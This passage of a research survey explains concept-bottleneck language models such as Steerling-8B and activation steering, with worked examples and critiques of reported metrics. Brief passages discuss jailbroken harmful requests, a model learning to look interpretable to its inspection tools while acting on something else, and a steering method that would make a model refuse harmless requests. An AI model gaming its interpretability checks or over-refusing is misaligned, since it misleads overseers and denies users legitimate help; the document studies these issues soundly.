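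Rankings of robot videos have the same problem. If the arm also tended to approach from the left in the videos where it held the chips by the edge of the bag, the learner might not be able to tell from 20 rankings whether the user liked the grip or the approach. Feature traces can mislead in the same way, for instance if they all begin at the same height, but the user can notice the fault by comparing the map with the feature's name. The 32 numbers in the representation of Tian and colleagues are unnamed, so the user cannot check them this way. If the arm squeezes the bag again, the user cannot change "held by the edge" from "no" to "yes" and has to rank more videos.

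Comparisons can convey distinctions that people make but can't describe, and they don't require anyone to list the right features in advance. The review by Bobu and colleagues suggests a compromise in which people rank behaviours by how strongly they express one chosen feature. The feature would keep its name and be easier to teach, but someone would still have to know which feature to ask about.

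## Language models trained with a layer of named concepts

Any set of concepts that people could write down is badly incomplete for open-ended text, even though a robot's user may be able to name every feature that matters for carrying a cup. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Suppose the text so far is "My landlord refuses to return my". The concepts "renting" and "legal dispute" make "deposit" more likely than "trombone", but they don't help to choose between "deposit" and "money". They also carry no information about grammar, or about a name that came up three sentences earlier.

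A language model with a strict bottleneck would therefore write poorly, so models with concept layers need another route for everything the list of concepts leaves out. This brings back the problems of leakage and side channels.

### Concept neurons with unnamed neurons beside them

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept layer to existing language models, first to classify text and then to write it. Their classification method resembles the label-free CBMs for images, in which other models supply the concepts and labels. ChatGPT lists between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset, and a separate model scores how similar in meaning each training text is to each concept. Before the concept layer is trained to predict these scores, a program sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept under a class other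 than the text's correct one.

The model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 98.1 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Without the correction, its accuracy was 93.1 percent.

The correction uses the right answer to change the concept labels. If ChatGPT listed "delicious food" as a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the dessert gets a score of zero for that concept. The neurons therefore learn partly to predict whether a review is positive, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that they detect their concepts better.

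The layer that chooses the next token takes input from both the concept neurons and a set of unnamed neurons. An extra training term discourages the unnamed neurons from carrying information about the concepts, because the model could otherwise generate text without using the concept neurons. To steer the model, a person sets a concept neuron to a high value, and a separate classifier then checks whether the text has the requested property. On Yelp reviews, Sun and colleagues report a steerability score of 0.95, where guessing between positive and negative would give 0.5. Sentiment is a favourable case because it affects a whole review and has only two values.

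### Reserving slots for chosen relations

In *ALIGNSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the language model fixed and attached a sparse autoencoder to one of its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros, from which it can rebuild the originals. Researchers usually train these networks without labels and then try to work out what each entry stands for. Yang and colleagues started without labels too, but then reserved a few entries, or *slots*, for concepts they had chosen.

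In this second phase, training rewards the reader for activating the right slot and for keeping the slots uncorrelated with the other entries. A small extra network also has to predict the answer from the slots alone. The remaining entries, 10,000 in the first experiment, hold the other information needed to rebuild the original numbers.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which the researchers had taught facts about 1,000 invented people. The concepts were six relations, such as birth city and university. Each relation got its own slot at a middle layer, but the relations were spread over several slots at the first layer.

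Yang and colleagues tested whether they could control the model's answers by asking about one relation while pushing its internal state toward the slot for another. For example, they would ask where Alice was born and push toward "university", and the test succeeded only if the model named Alice's university. This is more demanding than changing the sentiment of a review, since naming any other university counts as a failure. In a harder task with 20 relations, the model had to chain two facts, as in "the classmate of the mentor of Barbara". On that task, the intervention succeeded four times as often as it did with an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

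Every question in these experiments concerned relations on the list, so the concept set was nearly complete for the task. The questions were also fairly direct. The researchers tried questions rephrased by a stronger model, but left them out because many were too indirect for GPT-2.

### How Steerling-8B got its concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, went further by training a language model with a concept layer from the start. The model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, working on several tokens in a block at once. The results come from Guide Labs itself, and most appear in its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

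Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic pipeline called Atlas:

1. A program splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, gives each passage about 10 to 15 tags. This produced some 14 million different tags.
2. Another program sorts the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning and discards about 17,000 groups that Mistral Small rates as incoherent. Mistral Small names the rest, and the program merges near-duplicates.
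3. A smaller network learns to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, then labels the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics, such as "Blockchain-based digital assets" or "Infant feeding nutrition". The others cover tone (about 80), references to demographic groups (38) and categories that Guide Labs considers relevant to alignment (8). People designed the procedure and checked samples of its output, but they did not choose most of the concepts directly, the way Koh and colleagues chose bone spurs. Most of the labels describe what a text is about rather than what people want a model to do.

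The labels also fit the text only loosely. Mistral Small rated how well the assigned concepts fit new passages, on a scale where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The average was 2.94, and Guide Labs counts 2 as a success. Using the same model to write the tags, name the groups and judge the results could inflate the ratings. But people who rated small samples from the first two stages scored them about 0.4 points higher than the model did, so there is no sign of inflation in those stages.

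Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. Participants saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept, and said whether the words formed a recognisable idea. In 55 percent of responses the words clearly did, and in 17 percent they did not. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and at most 2.72 for names of related but different concepts.

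The names therefore describe the passages well, at least in this sample. But the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it cannot show that the model's internal value for a concept corresponds to what the concept's name describes.

### Splitting the internal state into three parts

The concept layer comes after all 32 ordinary layers of the model, just before it chooses a token. If h is the internal state at that point, the layer splits it into a sum:

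h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the part from *known concepts*, those in the Atlas list. A small network gives each concept a score k_i between 0 and 1, and each concept has a learned vector K_i. Then k̂ = Σ k_i K_i.
- û is the part from 101,196 *discovered concepts*, which work the same way but have no labels.
- ε is the *residual*, whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two.

In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

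People name the discovered concepts only after training, by looking at the tokens each one makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a concept for British spelling and another for typing errors. Such concepts may help people understand the model, even though people did not supply them.

The last step from state to token is linear. If W_y is the vector for token y, its score is

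score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and the first term is itself a sum with one entry per known concept. This is the basis for the company's claim that it can compute exactly how much each concept contributed to each token.

Predictions can bypass the concepts through the residual, although an earlier company post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describes the layer as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original state, and the output layer receives the same numbers it would have received without the split. Attaching 33,732 random vectors to any language model and defining the residual in the same way would give an equally exact sum. The layer's interpretability depends on how much the model relies on the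 residual and whether the concepts mean what their labels say.

### Training the layer

Four terms make up the training loss, all with equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens. L_concept penalises concept scores that disagree with the Atlas labels. Because the labels apply to whole passages, the program first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

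1 − Π(1 − k_t)

where k_t is the concept's score at token t. If a three-token passage has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can satisfy this term by activating the concept at any token in the passage, so the term does not teach it which words express the concept.

L_rec trains the discovered concepts to fill in what the correct known concepts would leave out, which shrinks the residual. L_indep penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts to discourage them from carrying the same information. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so some shared information can remain.

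To guard against leakage, Guide Labs also replaced the predicted concept scores with the labels early in training, as in the independent bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues, then gradually reduced the use of labels to half the time. In a test on a smaller model, reducing it to zero instead left the model's general ability unchanged but weakened the link between concepts and words. An LLM judge rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Without this substitution, training on text evidently pulls the concept vectors away from their labels.

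Guide Labs had to phase out the replacement because no labels are available when the model is in use. It did so during a final training stage of 150 billion tokens, which followed a main stage of 1.2 trillion. The tokens matched the names about as well afterwards, with an average score of 3.77 compared with 3.73 before. On the judge's scale, 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic and 4 means that only a few are.

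### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for 87.6 percent of the final model's predictions. To get this figure, the company takes the sizes of the three terms in a token's score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divides the two concept terms by the total:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts with labels from Atlas. That number matters most for judging whether supplied concepts guide the model.

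Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also be misleading. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The two groups of concepts cancel out, so the entire score comes from the residual, but the concepts' share under the formula is 10/11, or 91 percent.

Removing the residual from the trained model is a better test. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that the trained model depends little on the residual, though again it does not separate the contribution of known concepts from that of discovered ones. Training without a residual was much more harmful. In a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36.

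### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer to test whether it makes them weaker. Some models predicted the next token, as usual, and others filled in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. The company concludes that the layer makes models slightly weaker, by an amount that stays the same as they get larger.

The models with concepts improved faster as computation increased. For ordinary next-token models, the fitted curves imply that ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. Guide Labs attributes this partly to the smallest models having to carry the full concept list. The concept layer made up 89 percent of all parameters in a model with 9 million ordinary ones, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Some of the apparent catching up therefore came from this handicap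 shrinking as the models grew.

The computation budgets listed for the concept models differ by a factor of only about 31, although the report describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer for comparison, so nobody has directly measured the layer's effect on loss at that size.

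The company compares Steerling-8B with six other open models instead. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged 57.8 percent. The claim that it comes within about 10 percent of models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation is based on these averages. OLMo 2, the best of the six, scored almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B. All six date from 2023 to 2025 and are weak by current standards.

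Steerling-8B scored higher on average than two of the six models, LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3). This lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4 percent and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 52.9 and they averaged 54.0 and 54.6. Steerling-8B had scored only 14 percent on GSM8K before the final training stage, which added a large amount of mathematics. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training data as well as the concept layer. It still shows that a model with such a layer can reach ordinary performance for its size and budget.

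### Steering compared with asking

Guide Labs also uses the concept vectors for steering, adding them from one of the earlier layers onward. It scored the results using the protocol of *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling language models, including plain prompting. Mistral Small rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

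The table gives averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts. For the prompting baseline, the researchers put the concept's name and description before the text.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, and prompting had the better combined score. The gap nearly closes in the last row, but that row compares an improved model with prompts given to the older one. Steerling-8B is also a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was at a disadvantage. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an earlier company test that covered 100 concepts and compared steering only with doing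 nothing.

Before the final stage, steering toward about a third of the concepts had no effect at any strength. Guide Labs traced this to the fact that no concept vectors had been added during training. It therefore included four short rounds of training in which a program added a concept's vector and the model was rewarded for scoring that concept highly in the concept layer and for producing words typical of it.

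Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also tries to use concepts to prevent harmful answers. It reports that suppressing concepts and steering responses cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 80 to 29 percent. This did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuning was done on a different model, LLaMA-8B. One of the techniques records the pattern of concept scores for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model's response to another prompt. This would work even if no concept meant what its label says. It would also make the model refuse harmless requests, unless a separate mechanism controlled when it was applied.

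### An exact contribution can have the wrong label

The LessWrong forum user simulus argues in a short post, *Steerling-8B* (in *simulus shortform*), that rewarding the Steerling-8B model for concept scores that match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique". This is a nickname for training a model on the output of a tool that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce the output that training rewards while its decisions depend on something else. Steerling-8B could then appear interpretable without the listed concepts having any causal effect on what it does.

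The worry applies more to Steerling-8B than to the reader that Yang and colleagues built, because they kept the language model fixed and trained only the reader. Guide Labs trains the concept scores together with the rest of Steerling-8B, so the model could adapt to being read.

In Steerling-8B, a concept with a large contribution does have a causal effect on the output if the residual is held fixed, which partly answers simulus's fear that it would not. A probe on an ordinary model can detect a concept that the model never uses, but Steerling-8B's concept scores feed directly into its token scores. If a concept adds 2 to the score for "deposit", then removing it while holding the other parts fixed, including the residual, lowers that score by exactly 2. Recomputing the residual would restore the missing 2.

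But the exact arithmetic covers only the final step, after 32 layers of computation that nobody has broken down into concepts. In one example from the technical report, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends spreading the risk. The leading concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address", which describe the subject and style of the answer. A reply that encouraged the gamble might well have used the same concepts, so the list does not explain why the model gave good advice. Guide Labs says it does not claim the whole model is understandable. Steering starts in the earlier layers, so its effects are not exactly predictable either.

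An exact contribution also does not show that a concept's label is accurate. Guide Labs concedes this in its report, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Suppose the concept's score is 0.9 for texts about men's teams and 0.7 for texts about women's teams, and its vector adds twice the score to the token "he". The contributions are then 1.8 and 1.4. Both figures are correct, but a reader would learn only that "sports" made "he" more likely, not that the model was using the score to track gender.

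Evidence on whether the concepts mean what their names say is mixed. The tokens that concepts promote match their names fairly well on average, and did so even before the steering practice trained this directly. The announcement also reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent, where 50 would be chance. If the labels used for scoring came from Atlas, as the training labels did, this result measures how well the model reproduces machine labels, including their mistakes. Researchers could test meaning more directly, much as Bader and colleagues did with birds, by changing whether a text is about sports while keeping its other features the same, and checking whether the "sports" score changes accordingly.

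Outsiders can run such tests because Guide Labs released the model's weights. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running Steerling-8B on a small Nvidia computer. It is useful for anyone who wants to try the model, but it is not a controlled test of the model's concepts.

### Correct concept scores and useless text

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) found a clear case in which a model's writing was wrong even though its concept readings looked right. Their models write reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. During training, an encoder turns each real review into a code with 32 numbers per attribute, and small classifiers learn to read the attributes from the code. A language model learns to reproduce the review using the code.

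When the model is in use, there is no review to encode, so the code has to come from the requested attributes. The obvious method, *classifier inversion*, adjusts a code until the classifiers assign it the right attributes. Bing and Shao compared this method with a small network trained to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. Separate classifiers, not used in training, were then used to check the finished text. The table shows how often an attribute was correct.

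| Language model | Classifier inversion | Predicted average code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3% | 64.2% |

Chance was about 42.5 percent, so inversion gave almost no control, even though it satisfied the model's own classifiers. Its test was also easier, because it used combinations of attributes that had appeared in training, while the other method was tested on a new combination. Some of the texts repeated the same tokens, and others had nothing to do with reviews. An LLM judge rated none of 20 samples as fluent reviews. Measurements taken during training showed no sign of these problems.

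The inverted codes were three to seven times farther from the training codes than the codes that worked. The classifiers still labelled them confidently, but the language model had never learned to generate text from such codes. In the LLaMA model, the inverted codes changed the internal state about 40 times as much as a code from a real review did. Penalising codes for being too far from the training codes raised accuracy to 57.4 percent on the smaller GPT-2 and 52.8 percent on LLaMA, which supports this explanation. Even the best version was still at least 7 points less accurate than the predicted average codes.

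Bing and Shao also tried inversion on Yelp reviews with sentiment as the only attribute, where it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues reported 0.95 on Yelp, which is consistent with this result because they set a concept neuron directly instead of searching for a code that satisfied a classifier. A steerability score therefore depends on how the concepts are set as well as on the model.

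Guide Labs' steering scores avoid this problem because the judge read the generated text. A high score in the concept layer would have been poor evidence, because the practice rounds had rewarded the model for producing one whenever a program added the concept's vector. The practice rounds rewarded the choice of words separately because, according to the company's report, a high concept-layer score does not by itself make the text express the concept.

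## Steering a trained language model with concept directions

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with a concept layer from the start, but most language models have no such layer. Steering works on those models without changing their weights.

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect texts that express the concept, and texts that lack it or express its opposite.
2. Run the model on every text and record its internal state h at one chosen layer, averaged over the text's tokens.
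3. Average the states within each group and subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average with the concept and μ₋ the average without it.
4. While the model is in use, replace h with h + αv at that layer.

In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, an early version that computed v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The same year, *Representation Engineering* by Zou, Phan and colleagues used such directions to monitor models as well as control them. Later researchers averaged over many texts, which they now often generate with a language model.

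Suppose a model's internal state has only two numbers. Two cheerful texts give the states (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average (2, 1), and two neutral texts give (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which average (0, 0). The difference between the averages is v = (2, 1). When the model is about to complete "I feel", its state is h = (−1, −2). Each candidate word has a pair of numbers, (0, 0) for "okay", (1, 0) for "happy" and (1, 1) for "ecstatic". To score a word, the model multiplies each of the word's numbers by the matching number in h and adds the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

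| α | h + αv | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −2) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 4 | (7, 2) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

Each unit of α adds 2 to the score of "happy" and 3 to the score of "ecstatic". "Happy" becomes more probable at first because it started well ahead of "ecstatic", but "ecstatic" eventually overtakes it because its score rises faster.

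The subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups of texts, including accidental ones. If the second number stood for exclamation marks and one of the cheerful texts happened to be full of them, pushing the model towards cheerfulness would also push it towards exclamation marks.

### What happens as the push gets stronger

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of α for a simplified language model whose last step is linear, as in the example, and which has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The paper also assumes that every concept is a separate set of words, which makes the problem solvable but is far from true of real language.

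In this model, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, as it did for "happy". Words outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than words inside it. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Meanwhile, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, its loss increases by about

½ α² × V

For each word, let M be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after texts with the concept to its probability after texts without it. V is the variance of M over the words the model might write next, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small α quadruples the damage.

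Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always worsens general performance. Their mathematical result follows largely from assuming that the model was already perfect, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. Their experiments are more informative. They steered 11 language models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Loss on a million tokens of web text was consistently lowest near α = 0 and rose on both sides.

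Steering can improve a model's performance on a particular task. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), Wang, Hsu and colleagues examined how GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics without training it. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra built a direction from short texts with and without repetition, then edited the model's weights to use it. Wang and colleagues show that this edit is equivalent to a form of steering. A model can get better at mathematics while getting worse at predicting web text, so researchers have to measure both. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post, many papers either did not check for lost performance or measured it in ways that understated it.

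Language models rescale their internal state before choosing a word, so when α is large enough that αv is much larger than h, the choice depends almost entirely on v and very little on the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely words for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter".

A useful α is large enough to make the concept appear and small enough to keep the answer sensible. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mapped this range with 1.42 million steered responses, using three small models, 50 prompts and 150 concepts. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the prompt coherently and expressed the concept, and they excluded cases in which the unsteered model already succeeded. As α increased, the success rate rose and then fell. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, because that curve measures only how strongly the concept appears.

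The table shows the percentage of successes for directions computed by subtracting averages.

| Model | Surface form | Way of responding | Persona or topic | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 24 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 21 | 20 | 16 |

Surface form covers concepts such as writing in capitals or using emojis. Asking a clarifying question is an example of a way of responding, and a caring friend is an example of a persona. The rates are low partly because they pool all the strengths tested, including those far too weak or too strong. Someone who tuned α for each concept would get higher rates, but would have to tune it again for every new concept, because the useful range varied greatly in position and width. Two ways of computing v could also need strengths that differed by a factor of 20 in the same model.

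Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares the model's steered and unsteered internal states over the first six tokens and can often predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts absent from its training data, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.72 out of 1. Searching for a good α therefore takes much less compute, because researchers can abandon most bad settings after a few words.

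Developers can also partly predict from the example texts how well steering will work. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering works better when the differences between the model's representations of matched texts point in similar directions. If adding the concept shifts the representation by (2, 1) in one pair and (2, 0) in another, the average is (2, 0.5), which is close to both. If the shifts are (2, 0) and (−1, 2), the average is (0.5, 1), which is not close to either.

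### Steering compared with a written instruction

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it for what one wants. In AXBENCH, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on general-purpose instructions, using concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder entries. Prompting usually worked better. However, the choice of concepts may have put steering at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues decided against using these concepts because many were very specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems".

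Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how much a concept's specificity matters for steering. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts about language, sentiment and personality, at three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to be more repetitive at the first level, repeat itself by restating each point in other words at the second, and include the characters "(i.e.," at the third.

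GPT-4.1 mini, a language model from OpenAI, gave each response three scores from 0 to 4: one for the concept, one for following the user's instruction and one for fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean. The table averages the published scores over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and all three subject areas.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
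| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained direction | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

The last row shows RePS, which trains the direction on pairs of good and bad responses. For general aims, it did about as well as a plain prompt. Prompts with examples did better at every level. For exact wording, a direction computed as a difference of averages was barely better than doing nothing.

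The collapse in the last column fits the low success rates that Fan and colleagues found for surface form. Steering may do poorly on surface form partly because it pushes equally hard at every token, while a word such as "hooray" belongs in only one or two places. Fan and colleagues illustrate too strong a push with an answer that breaks down into a string of emojis.

Steering also had an advantage in this comparison because it used 70 training examples per concept and a value of α tuned on separate examples, while a plain prompt needed only a description. Xu and colleagues tested only one concept at a time, in single exchanges, so the results don't show which method works better over a long conversation. A prompt also works only if the model follows it, and a misaligned model might not. But anyone who proposes steering for ordinary control of style or topic has to explain why a sentence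 of instructions wouldn't be enough.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

Subtracting averages used to be practical for only a few concepts, because somebody had to collect matching texts for each. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write these texts. They wrote a sentence or two describing each of 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Two models then wrote about two million short stories in five languages and ten genres, for about 48 cents per pair. For each setting, the program first wrote a shared opening and then one story for each side, which reduces the accidental differences that end up in v.

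Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair as the unit because a single word does not determine a direction. "Courage" minus "cowardice" and "courage" minus "recklessness" would give different vectors, and both could be labeled "courage".

They also checked how many stories are needed to compute a direction. With eight stories per side, a direction already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. With 128 stories, the similarity was above 0.9. A direction computed from a few stories can therefore do well at detection while still depending heavily on which stories were used, and steering with it would partly push the model along chance features of that sample.

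The settled directions steered all three models tested, which had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their average scores at the best setting were between 1.18 and 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. The averages include steering towards both sides of nearly every pair.

A separate experiment tested steering as a defence against harmful requests that attackers had modified to get past a model's safety training. The researchers pushed the models away from the directions that those modifications had activated, and compared this with the same kind of push in random directions. Lower scores mean less harmful answers.

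| Model | No push | Random direction | Chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

The random directions are a control for separating the effect of the named concepts from that of strong steering in any direction, which may disrupt an attack that depends on precise conditions. They account for a third of the improvement for Qwen and almost none for Llama, although Llama's total improvement was also much smaller.

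The defence did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often, and at most 0.6 percent of their answers to these requests were safety refusals. However, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so few of them are likely to resemble dangerous ones. The answers may also have got worse in ways that the refusal rate does not measure, and the loss measurements of Taimeskhanov and colleagues give some reason to expect this.

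### Steering with a single neuron

A language model with 8 billion parameters already contains hundreds of thousands of directions, one for each neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector w and an activation a that depends on the current state h. When the neuron is active, the model replaces h with h + aw. This is the steering formula, except that the model computes the strength a from h, whereas in steering a person chooses it.

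In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors to steer open models, as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. A Claude agent or a simple search chose a neuron for each concept, using the passages that most activate the neuron, an automatic description of it, and the words it makes more likely. Steering along the neuron's output vector worked about as well as steering along directions that need training examples. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

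This is surprising because researchers had long regarded single neurons as too muddled to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds rather than what it responds to. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the software John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

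The result makes steering less work, since nobody has to write stories or label examples. But people can only pick from what the model has learned, rather than supply a concept of their own. If no neuron matches "the patient needs urgent care", the search returns the nearest substitute.

### One direction with four effects

Calling a direction a "joy direction" assumes that it has one meaning. Many researchers state this assumption as the *linear representation hypothesis*. The parts of the hypothesis that matter for steering are that a longer vector should mean more of the same concept and that the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts together.

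Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both. In the first, a single vector steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In the second, each of two vectors steers towards its own task, but adding both steers towards a third, unrelated one.

Simple arithmetic shows how such things are possible. The first counterexample has a mild relative in the table for "I feel", where the leading word changed from "okay" to "happy" to "ecstatic" as α grew. Nothing in the calculation requires those words to be related, and the numbers would work equally well for "okay", "invoice" and "violin". For the second, suppose that three words start with equal scores and two vectors change them as follows:

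| | "rain" | "invoice" | "violin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add v₁ | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Add v₂ | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Add both | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The first vector favours "rain" and the second "invoice", but together they favour "violin". Hewitt's vectors change whole responses and pass through many layers, so they may work in a more complicated way.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step until they had the desired effects. A defender of the hypothesis could object that such vectors are artificial, and that a difference of averages taken from real text would not behave this way. Hewitt replies that an average of internal states is also an odd object, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and that anyone who relies on "natural" directions should define them in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair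 challenge, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often an ordinary concept direction changes its meaning at another strength, which an engineer would need to know.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* comes closer to ordinary practice. It tests whether a sparse autoencoder finds a concept's entry among the main components of that concept's steering vector, as it should if the vector contains the concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching entry was among the top 20 components at most 0.4 percent of the time. The vectors may steer without containing the concept, or the autoencoder's entries may be poor or badly labelled, a problem for which Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence.

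Hewitt's experiments do not undo the measured successes of steering, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But a vector that makes a model more cheerful at α = 2 may not do so at α = 6, and adding a second vector for honesty may not make the model both cheerful and honest. A safety measure that combines several directions, or varies their strength from case to case, needs a test of each combination and strength that people will use, because the directions' labels are not enough to establish their effects.

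### Tracking a fact or expressing a theme

A concept bottleneck for knee x-rays should assign a high value to "bone spur present" when the knee has a bone spur and a low value when it does not. A value that does this *tracks* a fact about the world. A model *expresses* a concept if the concept is a theme or style of its output, whatever the facts are.

Steering in its basic form adds the same αv to every input. It is like setting "bone spur present" to "yes" for every patient. Anyone who knows αv can subtract it again and recover h, so the steered state contains exactly as much information about the input X as the original did:

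I(X; h + αv) = I(X; h)

Steering therefore cannot give a model a concept it lacks. If two situations differ in volume but have the same representation, their representations will still be identical after steering. The later layers may use the information already there better or worse, but only a test against the facts can show which.

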